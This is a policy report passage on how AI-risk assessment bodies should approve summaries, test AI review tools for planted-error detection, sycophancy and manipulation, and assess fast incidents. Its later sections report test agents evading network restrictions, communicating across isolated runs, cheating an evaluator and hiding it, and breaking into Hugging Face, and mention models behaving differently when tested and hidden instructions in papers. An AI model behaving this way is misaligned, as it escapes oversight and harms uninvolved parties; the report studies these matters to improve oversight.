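The US National Academies, the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel on AI avoid deletions by governments and can work faster. The IPCC gives governments at least eight weeks to review a draft report, which would have used up most of the time between the break-in at Hugging Face and the UN panel's brief on it. But a government that never approved a finding can easily dismiss it, and ministries have less reason to study the text closely. The AI Safety Report's advisory panel and the academies' sponsorship arrangements give at least a few officials a reason to read the text, which partly makes up for this.

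### Language models in the room

The IPCC last approved a summary in March 2023, the same week OpenAI released GPT-4. It has not held an approval session since models like today's became available, so any account of how delegations would use them in one is conjecture. The first chance to observe this should come in March 2027, when governments are due to consider the report on cities.

AI might solve some well-documented problems. In the 2022 overshoot dispute, interpreters at first conveyed China's concerns poorly. During the argument over the investment chart, an author regretted that nobody could message the Chinese delegation directly to ask what the problem was. Machine translation could help in both situations. It would need a fixed glossary for calibrated terms, since a loose translation of "likely" could start another dispute. A model could also summarize what had changed in contact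 groups that a delegate working alone had missed.

A model could link each sentence on the screen to the chapter passages that support it and show how its meaning has changed since the draft. It would need to check each sentence against both the chapter and the draft, because a weakened sentence is usually still true. Suppose a draft says "AI agents broke out of test environments in 2026", and a delegation proposes "AI agents may in some conditions exceed the limits of test environments". The chapter supports the new sentence, so only a comparison with the draft would show that the summary no longer reports an actual event.

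The same tools could help a delegation that wants weaker text. It could have a model search 2,000 pages for every caveat that supports a milder wording, then predict which version other governments would accept. Until now this has taken a large team of experts. The delegation could also use a model to raise objections in bulk. A summary of 10,500 words has about 420 sentences, and a session of five ten-hour days allows about seven minutes for each. If one delegation spent three minutes objecting to each sentence, it would use 21 hours, or 42% of the session.

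Buck and colleagues imagine delegations bringing their own AI agents to the approval session, with results that depend partly on whether the technology is American or Chinese. That would be a particular problem for a report on AI risk, since a delegation might ask a company's model to review findings about that company. Buck and colleagues also expect outsiders to use AI to measure how far a summary departs from the report's chapters. Governments might then hesitate to weaken a finding, because anyone could expose the change within hours.

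Authors could also misuse predictions of government objections. They already drop material they expect governments to reject. Before the 2022 mitigation session, they removed a chart on how feasible different ways of cutting emissions were, partly because of hostile written comments. A model that forecast objections might lead them to remove more, and nobody outside the writing team would notice.

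### Safeguards

An AI body run by its experts should not adopt line-by-line approval. It could instead hold a two-day session in which governments question the authors about a near-final summary and propose clearer wording. The authors would decide which changes to accept, and any government could attach a signed statement of up to 300 words. This would give officials a reason to read the text without giving them the power to delete findings. Governments would feel less ownership of the summary than if they had approved it, but the body could publish on time.

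If the founding governments insist on approving the summary, the body should at least disclose any finding that governments remove. An annex should print the authors' last version and name the countries that objected. A government would then gain less by blocking a finding than by recording its disagreement, as the United States eventually did with the investment chart.

Each delegation should submit a ranked list of its objections a week before the session, and the meeting should discuss only the top 20 from each list. Delegations could group together to raise more. A delegate should have to explain every objection in person, whether or not an AI model helped to write it. Banning the models would be pointless, because delegates could still consult them on their phones.

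The body should run one tracing tool for everyone, using an open-weight model on its own computers. For every proposed change, the tool would show the draft, the new wording and the relevant chapter passage, and mark any lost meaning. The authors would decide whether the tool was right. Mach and colleagues published their list of 886 revisions, which would make a good trial set if independent readers first marked the ones that weakened a finding.

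Sessions should also end at a fixed time. Any sentence still in dispute would go into the summary in the authors' wording, with the objections beside it. Delaying would no longer help objectors, and delegates would not lose their say because they had to leave before a session that ran late was over.

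## Testing the AI tools

The procedures for drafting, review and approval rely on software to catch what tired people miss, such as a dropped qualification, an unanswered comment or a sentence that a government has weakened. A developer's benchmark score is poor evidence that a tool can do this. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) put known errors into scientific papers and asked three leading models to review them, giving each the same one-sentence instruction. On astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Much longer instructions tripled Gemini's rate but added less than one percentage point to GPT-5.5's. An assessment body therefore has to test each model with the instructions, settings and kinds of document it will use.

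Before relying on a tool, the body needs evidence that the tool works on the body's own drafts, in every language and region the report covers, and after each version change. It also needs to know how easily an interested party could manipulate the tool, and whether people become less careful when they use it. The body should repeat these tests because the models, the drafts and the users' habits change.

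### Planting errors

The most direct test is to insert known mistakes into a draft and count how many the tool finds. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, 15 on astrophysics and 15 on machine learning. The errors were in the mathematics, numbers, citations or consistency of the text. They ranged from subtle, such as a slight change to a value quoted from another paper, to blatant, such as a reversal of a cited paper's conclusion. Each AI system also reviewed a copy of every paper without the planted errors, so the researchers could count false alarms. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to these clean copies were false, but among the leading systems' objections to mathematics, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

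It takes several attempts to write errors that are hard enough to test the AI tools. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and had to start again because the models found the first set too easily. *FLAWS* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to write errors, then discarded any that were invalid or too easy, which left 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's. Using two models to write the errors also makes the test less likely to favour either one.

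On Litvak's final set, the best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the researchers' statement that they had reported every measure and exclusion. Without it, readers cannot rule out that the researchers reported only the results that suited them. Assessments are prone to the same kind of error because authors lose qualifications as they condense a text, so omissions should make up a large part of the body's test set. Litvak's systems had only the altered papers, so the body should also give its tool the sources.

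Both studies included little human checking. Litvak checked only some of the planted errors by hand. Zubeldia and colleagues, who had built one of the systems they tested, mostly used other models to decide whether a review had found an error, and compared those decisions with a person's on only one paper. They spent only about $930 on AI services, so an assessment body's main expense would be its experts' time.

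A body could run the test as follows.

1. Experts plant about 200 errors in copies of old and current drafts, no more than a few per chapter, and keep a list of them.
2. The tool checks the altered copies alone, some reviewers check them without the tool, and other reviewers check them with it.
3. Everyone also checks some clean copies, without knowing which ones they are.
4. Someone who did not plant the errors counts what the tool, the people and the pairs each caught, how many false alarms they raised and how long they took.

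The body must never plant errors in the working draft itself, because one of them might reach publication.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose a person and a tool each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss 1% of errors (0.1 × 0.1). But if the tool misses 60% of the errors that the person misses, both will miss 6% (0.1 × 0.6). Out of 200 planted errors, both would miss 12 instead of 2.

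| | Tool catches | Tool misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person catches | 172 | 8 | 180 |
| Person misses | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Language models do tend to fail together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even if different companies had built them. This 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is a different measure from the 60% in the example.

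Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) came closer to the example in a later study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. At an error rate of 8%, each model therefore shared roughly 60% of its errors with any one of the others (7.7 × 8%).

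Hossain and colleagues convert such overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of models and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. For these three models *ρ* was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models from seven families counted as little more than two.

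A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer, so they could outvote a model that was right.

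Combining tools helps find errors, because one correct flag is enough if a person checks it. Litvak's systems together found 93 errors, 22 more than the best one alone. Zubeldia and colleagues tested systems on the astrophysics papers, and two of the strongest found the same citation and number errors no more often than chance would predict. One always retrieved the cited papers, while the other often wrote and ran code to check calculations. A body will probably gain more from tools that work in different ways than from several chatbots with the same instructions, though each extra tool adds false alarms for people to check.

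Even so, all eleven systems in Litvak's ranking missed the same seven errors out of 100. If they had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. None of these studies measured how often a model and a human reviewer miss the same errors, so a body has to measure that in its own test.

### Effects on the people using the tools

The table assumes that people accept the tool's correct flags and read as carefully as they would without it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI advice was right 75% of the time. People rejected about 28% of the correct advice and followed about 61% of the incorrect advice. Richer ways of presenting the advice changed how often people followed it but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

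If a reviewer behaved like this, the benefit of the tool in the example would almost disappear. The tool catches eight errors that the person would miss, but a reviewer who rejects 28% of correct flags would lose about two of them. The person catches eight that the tool misses, but a reviewer who relies on the tool and reads less carefully might find only four. Together they would miss 18 errors (the 12 that neither catches, plus two and four), compared with 20 for either alone. So the test has to include people working with the tool, and a body can't just add up what each catches separately.

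People may not learn from experience that a tool is unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a language model, which always argued for the right answer with some people and the wrong answer with others.

| | Persuaded by the model that was always right | Persuaded by the model that was always wrong |
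|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| People never learned the correct answer | 38% | 48% |

Assessment authors are usually like the participants who got no feedback, because nobody can tell them the correct confidence level for a disputed finding. Experts might resist bad advice in their own field better than the participants did on general puzzles (the first experiment used psychology students), but authors often have to judge evidence from neighbouring fields too.

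AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people with access to AI advice that was usually wrong almost stopped saying they didn't know. They became more confident and, when nothing was at stake, got fewer questions right than people without the advice. Paying them for accuracy only partly solved the problem. This is a particular danger for an assessment of AI risk, where "the evidence does not settle this" will often be the right finding.

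A body can supply some of the missing feedback by mixing altered passages into reviewers' practice work and telling them afterwards which ones they missed. Airports do something similar with software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage. It may also help for the tool to withhold advice when it has little basis for it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found that experts who received constant advice gradually engaged with it less, while those whose tool sometimes withheld advice stayed more engaged and were more often correct in their final answers.

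### Models that agree with the user

Language models also tend to adopt the user's view, which is called sycophancy. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked three models questions about mathematics and medicine and then challenged their answers. The models changed their answers to match the challenge in 58% of cases. Most of these changes were improvements, but in about 15% of all cases the model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Those models are now out of date, so a body would need to repeat the test on current ones.

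People tend to like sycophancy in AI models. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with an agreeable model became more convinced that they were right and trusted the model more. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. User satisfaction is therefore a bad basis for choosing a tool to check authors' work.

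To test for sycophancy, a body can give the model the same finding and sources twice, once saying that the author thinks the wording is too strong and once saying that the author thinks it is too weak. The body then counts how often the model's verdict changes. In ordinary use, the model should not receive the author's opinion.

### Languages, regions and manipulation

As with screening, a good average can hide poor results on the literature that a tool's training covered least. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models detailed instructions but no access to the cited papers, the models caught 17% of planted citation errors in astrophysics and 47% in machine learning. Some of the machine-learning errors were easier, but the models' training also seemed to have covered that field better. A system that read the cited papers did almost equally well in both fields, catching 47% of the errors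 in astrophysics and 53% in machine learning. This suggests that giving a tool the sources would also help with research from countries that its training data cover poorly, though the study did not test that.

A body should plant errors in drafts and sources in each language it uses, including documents originally written in that language, because text translated from English may be easier for the models. It will need many errors in each language. If a tool catches 90% of them in English and 80% in Arabic, the gap could easily be due to chance with 50 errors in each language, but would be clear with 200.

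Tests for manipulation should use documents that someone has tried to rig, such as the papers in which some researchers have put hidden instructions. A tool may also judge famous authors less strictly. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes a suitable test, in which researchers attributed manuscripts to authors from either highly ranked universities or invented institutions that sounded small. The test for developer bias, which swaps the companies' names in an incident report, could likewise include an unknown company to check whether the tool favours well-known ones. People outside the team that runs the tool should design these attacks and try new ones each year.

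### Changes of version

Companies update some models without changing their names, and the two commercial review tools gave no version number, so Litvak had to record the date of each test. A newer version may also do worse on a particular task. Claude Opus 4.6 found 59 of the errors in Litvak's test, and Claude Opus 4.8 found 52. The difference could be due to chance, but a body that assumed the newer model was better would have had no evidence for that.

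The body should use the same model version throughout a report where it can, and repeat the planted-error test after any change to the model, its instructions or its settings. It should run each test several times, since even the same version gives varying answers. The planted errors must stay secret, or they may end up in later models' training data.

Smaller checks can run every month. Suppose a tool normally catches 90% of errors, and the body suspends it if it misses ten or more of 50 new errors. A tool still catching 90% would fail this check about 2% of the time. If its catch rate had fallen to 80%, it would fail about 56% of the time, so the body would probably notice the drop within two months.

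The provenance record for each finding includes the model's version, instructions and output. It should also list every document the tool received. The IPCC's workshop briefing raises the question of how to make such a record clear to policymakers and the public. One way is to attach a two-sentence explanation to each main finding and keep the full technical record as supporting material. If the body later discovers a fault in the tool, it can use the record to identify which findings to recheck.

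### Losing a model

Suppliers retire commercial models, sometimes at short notice, and the IPCC's briefing lists losing a model during an assessment as an unsolved problem. A government can also cut off access. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. If an international panel had depended on those models, most of its members would have lost access.

An open-weight model on the body's own computers is the best protection against losing access, since nobody can withdraw it remotely, but it still has to pass the same tests. Zubeldia and colleagues tried two small open-weight models that other researchers had trained to review papers, and neither found more than 3% of the planted errors. Larger ones may do much better, but the body should test them before it needs them. It should also practise working for a week without any AI, to learn which deadlines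 it could still meet.

### Who runs the tools and who tests them

Al Khourdajie calls the IPCC a "producer" if it runs AI tools itself and an "assessor" if it judges AI-assisted work that others have published. As a producer, it needs written rules for choosing the tools, operating them and evaluating the results. As an assessor, it needs authors who know the methods well enough to recognise their weaknesses.

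In Al Khourdajie's proposal, running the AI tools and testing them are complementary roles, and the same organisation could take on both. A body on AI risk should assign them to different people. Staff who have spent a year building a screening tool will want it to succeed, and if they know which errors have been planted in the test, they may unconsciously adjust the tool to suit it. A separate team of two or three people should keep the planted errors secret, score the results and publish them. A small body could pay a university group to do this. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report could also test each other's tools, but they share a leader, so a university would be more clearly independent.

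The IPCC's briefing says that experts must be able to override AI output, but leaves open whether the whole organisation, each working group or each chapter team should set the rules. An author should be free to stop using a tool in her own chapter. The testers should be able to suspend the tool everywhere, and only they should be able to restore it. The chair and the technical staff have deadlines, so they would be tempted to keep a faulty tool running.

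### An acceptance checklist

As with screening tools, the body should set the pass marks in advance.

| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The tool works on the body's own tasks | Catch and false-alarm rates from about 200 planted errors, many of them omissions, and from clean copies |
| It helps the people who use it | Reviewers with the tool miss clearly fewer errors than reviewers without it in the same time |
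| It does not just repeat other checks | A count of the errors that both the tool and the reviewers miss |
| It works across languages and regions | Separate catch rates, with about 200 errors for each language |
| It resists manipulation | Results on rigged documents that outsiders designed |
| It does not follow the user's opinion | The share of verdicts that change when the author's stated view changes |
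| It is stable | Repeated runs, a new test after every change and monthly checks |
| Others can trace its effects | An outsider uses the log to reconstruct how it influenced one finding |
| The body can manage without it | A backup that has passed the same tests, and a trial week without AI |
| Someone can stop it | The names of the testers who can suspend it, and a written rule that the chair cannot overrule them |

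A tool that passes a test should be approved only for the task tested. A model that reliably finds dropped qualifications in English may be useless for sorting comments in Chinese. A tool that fails one item may still be safe for work where that item doesn't matter, such as checking the arithmetic in a table that a person will check again.

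## Assessing AI risk at speed and with restricted evidence

Consensus bodies designed most of their procedures for reports that take a year or more, but events in AI can require a judgment much sooner. Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked its infrastructure on 11 July 2026. Ten days later OpenAI announced that the attackers were its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability, according to Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. The UN's scientific panel on AI published its assessment of the breach on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's announcement.

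### What differs from climate science

AI systems change while assessors write about them, whereas the warming caused by a tonne of carbon dioxide stays the same while the IPCC writes about it. The *First Key Update* to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim report from October 2025, found that the length of software task leading systems could complete half the time had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year. It also said that evidence of AI systems misleading their evaluators came mainly from laboratories, and that what this meant for real-world use was very uncertain. Nine months later, OpenAI's agents had cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it and broken into another company's systems, so a government still relying on the October statement would have been badly out of date.

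Climate scientists can work largely from public measurements, but OpenAI held the logs of its own agents. Three days after its announcement, other AI executives were demanding more details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers but gave no date. European law probably didn't require one, because the EU's AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market, as Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. Governments withhold evidence too. The White House chose not to publish its framework for evaluating the most capable AI systems, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #79* (2026).

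There are few past cases. Covino and colleagues call the breach the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish on their own. If a body counts one such case in a year, and cases occur at random and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one in 40 years to more than five a year. Neither assumption is reliable, because developers keep testing more capable agents and may not disclose every incident. Hiscott and colleagues report that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure test environments, so even the count depends on how a case is defined.

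The systems under assessment may also help write the assessment. Some of the evidence about the breach is messages and reasoning that the agents produced, and the obvious tool for searching these logs is another language model, perhaps from the same developer. That model might share the agents' weaknesses or follow an instruction an agent left in the logs. An assessment body can use a model to find relevant passages, but people should read every passage that supports a finding, along with the surrounding text.

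### The UN panel's brief on the breach

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had planned to update its July report through the year with thematic briefs on new developments. Without these briefs, governments would have waited for the panel's next annual report, which will inform a UN meeting in May 2027.

The first of these, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, draws on disclosures by both companies, wider research and an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, and compromised parts of both companies' systems, all without a person directing the individual steps.

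METR published its findings in August, so the panel had three to seven weeks to use them. The wait was worthwhile because a brief published in July would probably have missed technical details that emerged at a security conference in early August. According to Küsters, these details showed many copies of the model sharing ways to break in, rather than a single rogue agent.

The panel concluded that stopping the breach gave no assurance that people would keep control of more capable agents, which might understand safeguards and plan around them. It did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, but did not treat that uncertainty as evidence of safety. In a passage that Tucker and colleagues quote, the brief mentions experts who think outcomes such as human extinction are highly unlikely. The July report's section on AI agents does not mention such experts.

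The panel separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. That is good practice, but some of the most disputed statements fall between the two.

| Statement | Kind | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Agents compromised parts of two companies' systems | Observation | Company disclosures and METR's investigation |
| Some agents willingly risked their own reward to help the group | Interpretation | The agents' actions and messages |
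| Current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own | Generalisation | The breach and wider research |
| More capable agents could escape human control | Projection | Reasoning from the same mechanisms, with no probability attached |

Tucker and colleagues object to the panel's claims about the agents' motives. In a note in the brief, the panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, yet elsewhere it wrote that agents "willingly" took a risk that they called a "sacrifice". The critics argue that a model's written reasoning reflects only what text is plausible given its training and the situation, so it can't reveal an intention. That is a good reason to avoid "willingly", but the messages are still evidence. If one agent posted a password and another used it a minute later, the message would have helped cause the break-in whatever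 either agent intended. The panel could have reported what the agents wrote and did without attributing motives to them.

The critics also ask why the panel chose this incident for its first brief, and why it treated the breach as a problem specific to AI agents. They see a familiar failure of secure design and oversight: a company gave its agents a fixed goal and weak rules, and they took harmful shortcuts. The panel partly agrees, since its note attributes the behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. The two sides differ more over legal liability, which the critics consider reason enough to act. The panel raised difficulties with liability, such as proving causation and handling losses too large for one firm to cover.

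The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options and made no recommendations. But on the day of publication, the UN's own news service ran the headline *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (reproduced in Global Issues, 2026). The panel's press release was partly responsible, because it quoted a member as saying "we need to adapt existing safeguards". It also described the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling", which the news service turned into a claim about "firewalls", a specific kind of network barrier. A body should check its press release for lost qualifications as carefully as its summary. Four days after publication, attention moved to the panel's links with AI companies' funders, which Ahmed had investigated.

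It is unclear how much review the brief received. The panel released it as an "advance unedited version", a label for text that UN editors have not finished preparing. The label is unrelated to scientific review, and the press release does not mention any outside reviewers.

### What speed cost in review and breadth

Bengio and colleagues had faced the same problem a year earlier with the International AI Safety Report. They decided that AI was advancing too quickly for one report a year, so they issued two interim Key Updates between full editions. The *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards and risk management.

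| | UN brief | First Key Update | Second Key Update | Full 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2026 | October 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
| Subject | One incident and what it implies | Capabilities and selected risks | Safeguards and risk management | Capabilities, risks and safeguards |
| Writers | The 40-member panel | 18 | 13 | Over 30 |
| Outside advice or comments | None mentioned in the press release | Governments' advisory panel, 23 senior advisers and five other people | The same advisory panel and senior advisers, and three other people | Subject experts, advisory panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups |

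The Key Updates kept the advisers but describe no round of review by companies or civil society groups. They were also narrower. In the second, for example, Bengio and colleagues left discussion of measures that help society absorb harm from AI for the full report. Its 13 writers still covered 175 references on a single subject, so governments probably lost little depth.

The updates may not have been much faster to produce than the full report. The first update, published in October, gave test results as of August, and the full report, published in February, covered research published before December, so both gaps were about two months. The main advantage of the updates was that governments did not have to wait for the next edition.

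The UN panel gave up more breadth by building its brief around a single incident, and readers can't tell whether anyone outside the panel checked it. Even a one-week review by five outside experts would have helped, though the panel might then have missed the week when world leaders gathered in New York. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had proposed a compromise for urgent reports, in which a small working group would approve a preliminary draft for publication, then issue a final version after consulting a larger expert committee. The UN panel also promised updated versions of its brief, but the word "unedited" leaves it unclear whether they will change the findings or only correct the punctuation.

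### Using evidence that others cannot see

Companies decide how much to disclose, so even with more time the panel would have lacked some of the evidence it needed. Bengio and colleagues' *Second Key Update* cites a study of 20 organisations that reported on how they manage AI risks. Few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their safeguards worked in practice. A body that uses only public evidence will know most about the companies that publish most, and may judge them more harshly than secretive ones.

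One remedy is to let two or three named experts read a company's logs and unpublished tests in confidence. The body and the company would first publish an agreement that lets the company remove details that could help attackers, but not change or delay a finding. The experts would then state which of the draft's claims the material supports and which it contradicts. Drug regulators examine unpublished trial data in a similar way.

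If only some experts can see restricted material, the other authors would have to take their word for what it shows, which conflicts with the principle that outsiders should be able to check an assessment. Experts who hope for access next time may also be lenient toward those who grant it. The body should change the experts regularly and give no more than medium confidence to any finding that depends on material only they have seen. The authors could raise the rating after a second team has examined the same material.

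Independent evaluators can publish much more of what they find. METR's investigation gave the UN panel a source besides the two companies. But if the panel, its critics and governments all depend on one investigation, a mistake in it will affect all of them. A second evaluator could reanalyse a random sample of the logs. Every evaluator should also list what it asked for and did not receive.

The assessment body should do the same by printing, beside each main finding, what it requested, from whom, what answer it got and how the missing material could change the conclusion. The Key Updates already mark references with an asterisk if an AI company published them, or if at least half of a preprint's authors work for one. The asterisks show readers where a finding depends on companies' own accounts, but not what those companies left out.

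A company's refusal to share evidence is also evidence, though often weak. Suppose authors think there is a 30% chance that a company's logs show a serious safeguard failure. If companies withhold the logs in 90% of such cases and in 60% of harmless ones, a refusal raises the chance to 39% (0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.42)). If companies with harmless logs withheld them only 10% of the time, a refusal would raise it to 79%. A norm of routine disclosure would make each refusal stronger evidence of a failure. Until one exists, authors should report refusals without treating them as admissions of failure.

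### Correcting a fast assessment

An assessment written in weeks will contain more mistakes than one written in years, and new evidence will overtake it sooner. The IPCC's error protocol, adopted after the mistake about Himalayan glaciers, is a good starting point for correcting such assessments. Anyone can report a possible error. The report's authors and the scientists who led it decide whether it is one, and the IPCC publishes the correction. The protocol covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had, which excludes differences of opinion and evidence that appeared later.

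Those exclusions keep the IPCC from constantly reopening old reports, but new evidence will be the most common reason to change an assessment of AI. A body that assesses AI risk therefore also needs a procedure for updating its reports when new evidence appears, and it should not present those updates as admissions of error.

| Notice | When the body uses it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The text was wrong on the evidence available at the time | Public notice of a possible error in two working days; decision in 14 days |
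| Update | New evidence changes a finding | Warning beside the finding in seven days; new text in 30 days if a main finding no longer holds |
| Change of judgment | The authors now weigh the same evidence differently | At the next planned revision, with reasons |

If the UN panel had written in July that a single agent broke into Hugging Face, it would have had to revise that claim after the August details. An update would have been enough if the text had warned that the companies' accounts were incomplete, but the panel would have owed readers a correction if it had stated the claim as settled.

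The review editor should decide whether a reported mistake is an error, because the authors have a reason to play it down. The provenance records would show which other findings use the same source. The UN panel has promised to list earlier versions of its brief, which will let readers compare the texts, but each new version should also come with a short list of changes and the reason for each. Every main finding should carry its own date and version number, since people and chatbots will copy single sentences and may keep repeating one that the body has withdrawn.

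### A 90-day assessment

The plan below is an untested illustration. Its purpose is to assess whether current safeguards are enough to keep AI agents with hacking ability inside the environments where developers test them. It covers agents that can find and exploit software weaknesses, work for at least eight hours without human approval, and run in many copies at once. It excludes agents that customers already use.

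The authors have to define "suffice" before they see the evidence. Here, safeguards suffice if fewer than one run in 1,000 ends with an agent reaching an outside system and staying there for more than an hour before anyone stops it. The threshold is low because agents can make many attempts. In the *Second Key Update*, Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who hid instructions in a model's input succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries. If the tries were independent, each had a 6.7% chance of success, and an attacker with 100 tries would succeed 99.9% of the time.

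Showing that safeguards suffice is much harder than showing that they do not. If evaluators see no escapes in *n* independent runs, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the escape rate is about 3/*n*. With a threshold of one escape in 1,000 runs, they would need about 3,000 runs without an escape to support a "yes", but three escapes in 300 runs would be enough for a "no". Some AI systems can also recognise tests and behave differently in them, so even 3,000 clean runs would justify only a cautious "yes". Developers could complain that the test is biased against them. The body should therefore publish the measured rate, so that readers can apply a different threshold, and allow "not enough evidence to judge" as a third answer.

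The authors could take a checklist of safeguards from the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), whose companion report sets out ten principles for managing risks from agents, including least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), interruptibility and multi-agent stability. For each principle, the authors would record which developers apply it, whether outsiders have tested it and whether it has failed in a known incident.

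The team would have eight authors, a review editor who takes no part in the writing, and three experts with access to confidential material. Ninety days is too short to recruit people, negotiate access and test software, so the body would need a standing pool of experts, AI tools that had already passed its acceptance tests, and signed agreements with developers.

| Days | Work | Who | Permitted AI use |
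|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Publish the question, threshold, calendar and declarations of interest; record private judgments | Authors, review editor | None |
| 6–20 | Search public evidence; send requests to developers, who must answer by day 20 | Authors, staff | Searching, screening and translating |
| 15–35 | Examine restricted evidence; run tests | Named experts, independent evaluators | Open-weight models on the body's computers index the logs |
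| 30–42 | Write up to 20 pages | Authors | Checking citations and dropped qualifications |
| 43–50 | First review, of the whole draft | 15 outside experts; developers may report factual errors | Grouping comments |
| 51–60 | Revise; stop accepting new evidence on day 60 | Authors | Checking that promised changes appear in the text |
| 61–68 | Second review, of the main findings and changed passages | First-round reviewers, governments, civil society groups | Grouping comments |
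| 69–75 | Revise; submit signed dissents by day 75 | Authors | Checking changes, but not writing dissents |
| 76–82 | Check the replies to comments, apply the stopping rules and agree the answer | Review editor, authors | None |
| 83–89 | Remove details that could help attackers; translate the summary | Named experts, translators | Draft translations, which people check |
| 90 | Publish, with the dissents and the list of withheld evidence | The body | None |

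The workload is manageable because the draft is short. If 15 reviewers each send 20 comments, and a comment takes ten minutes to handle, the authors would spend a total of 50 hours on the first round, or just over six hours each. The second round is harder on governments with small technical staffs, which would have only eight days to comment. Publishing the calendar on day 1 would help them prepare, and the body could hold late comments for the next revision.

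Stopping rules tell the authors in advance when to narrow the assessment, delay it or stop work.

- If fewer than two developers have provided usable evidence by day 35, the body stops work on the yes-or-no answer. It publishes what it knows and who refused.
- If an AI tool fails a check, people take over its task. If they can't finish in time, the authors drop the least important findings.
- If anyone discovers an immediate danger, the body tells the affected companies and governments at once and does not wait for day 90.
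- If new evidence after day 60 would reverse the answer, the body may take one extension of 14 days. Other late evidence goes into a dated note.
- If the authors have not answered a serious objection by day 82, the review editor holds back that finding and the body publishes the rest.

The body would revise the assessment 180 days after publication, or sooner if a developer released a much more capable agent, someone verified another escape, or a company disclosed evidence it had withheld. If the revision date passed without a new version, the body would leave the assessment online but mark it as expired, so that a minister who found it a year later would know not to rely on it.
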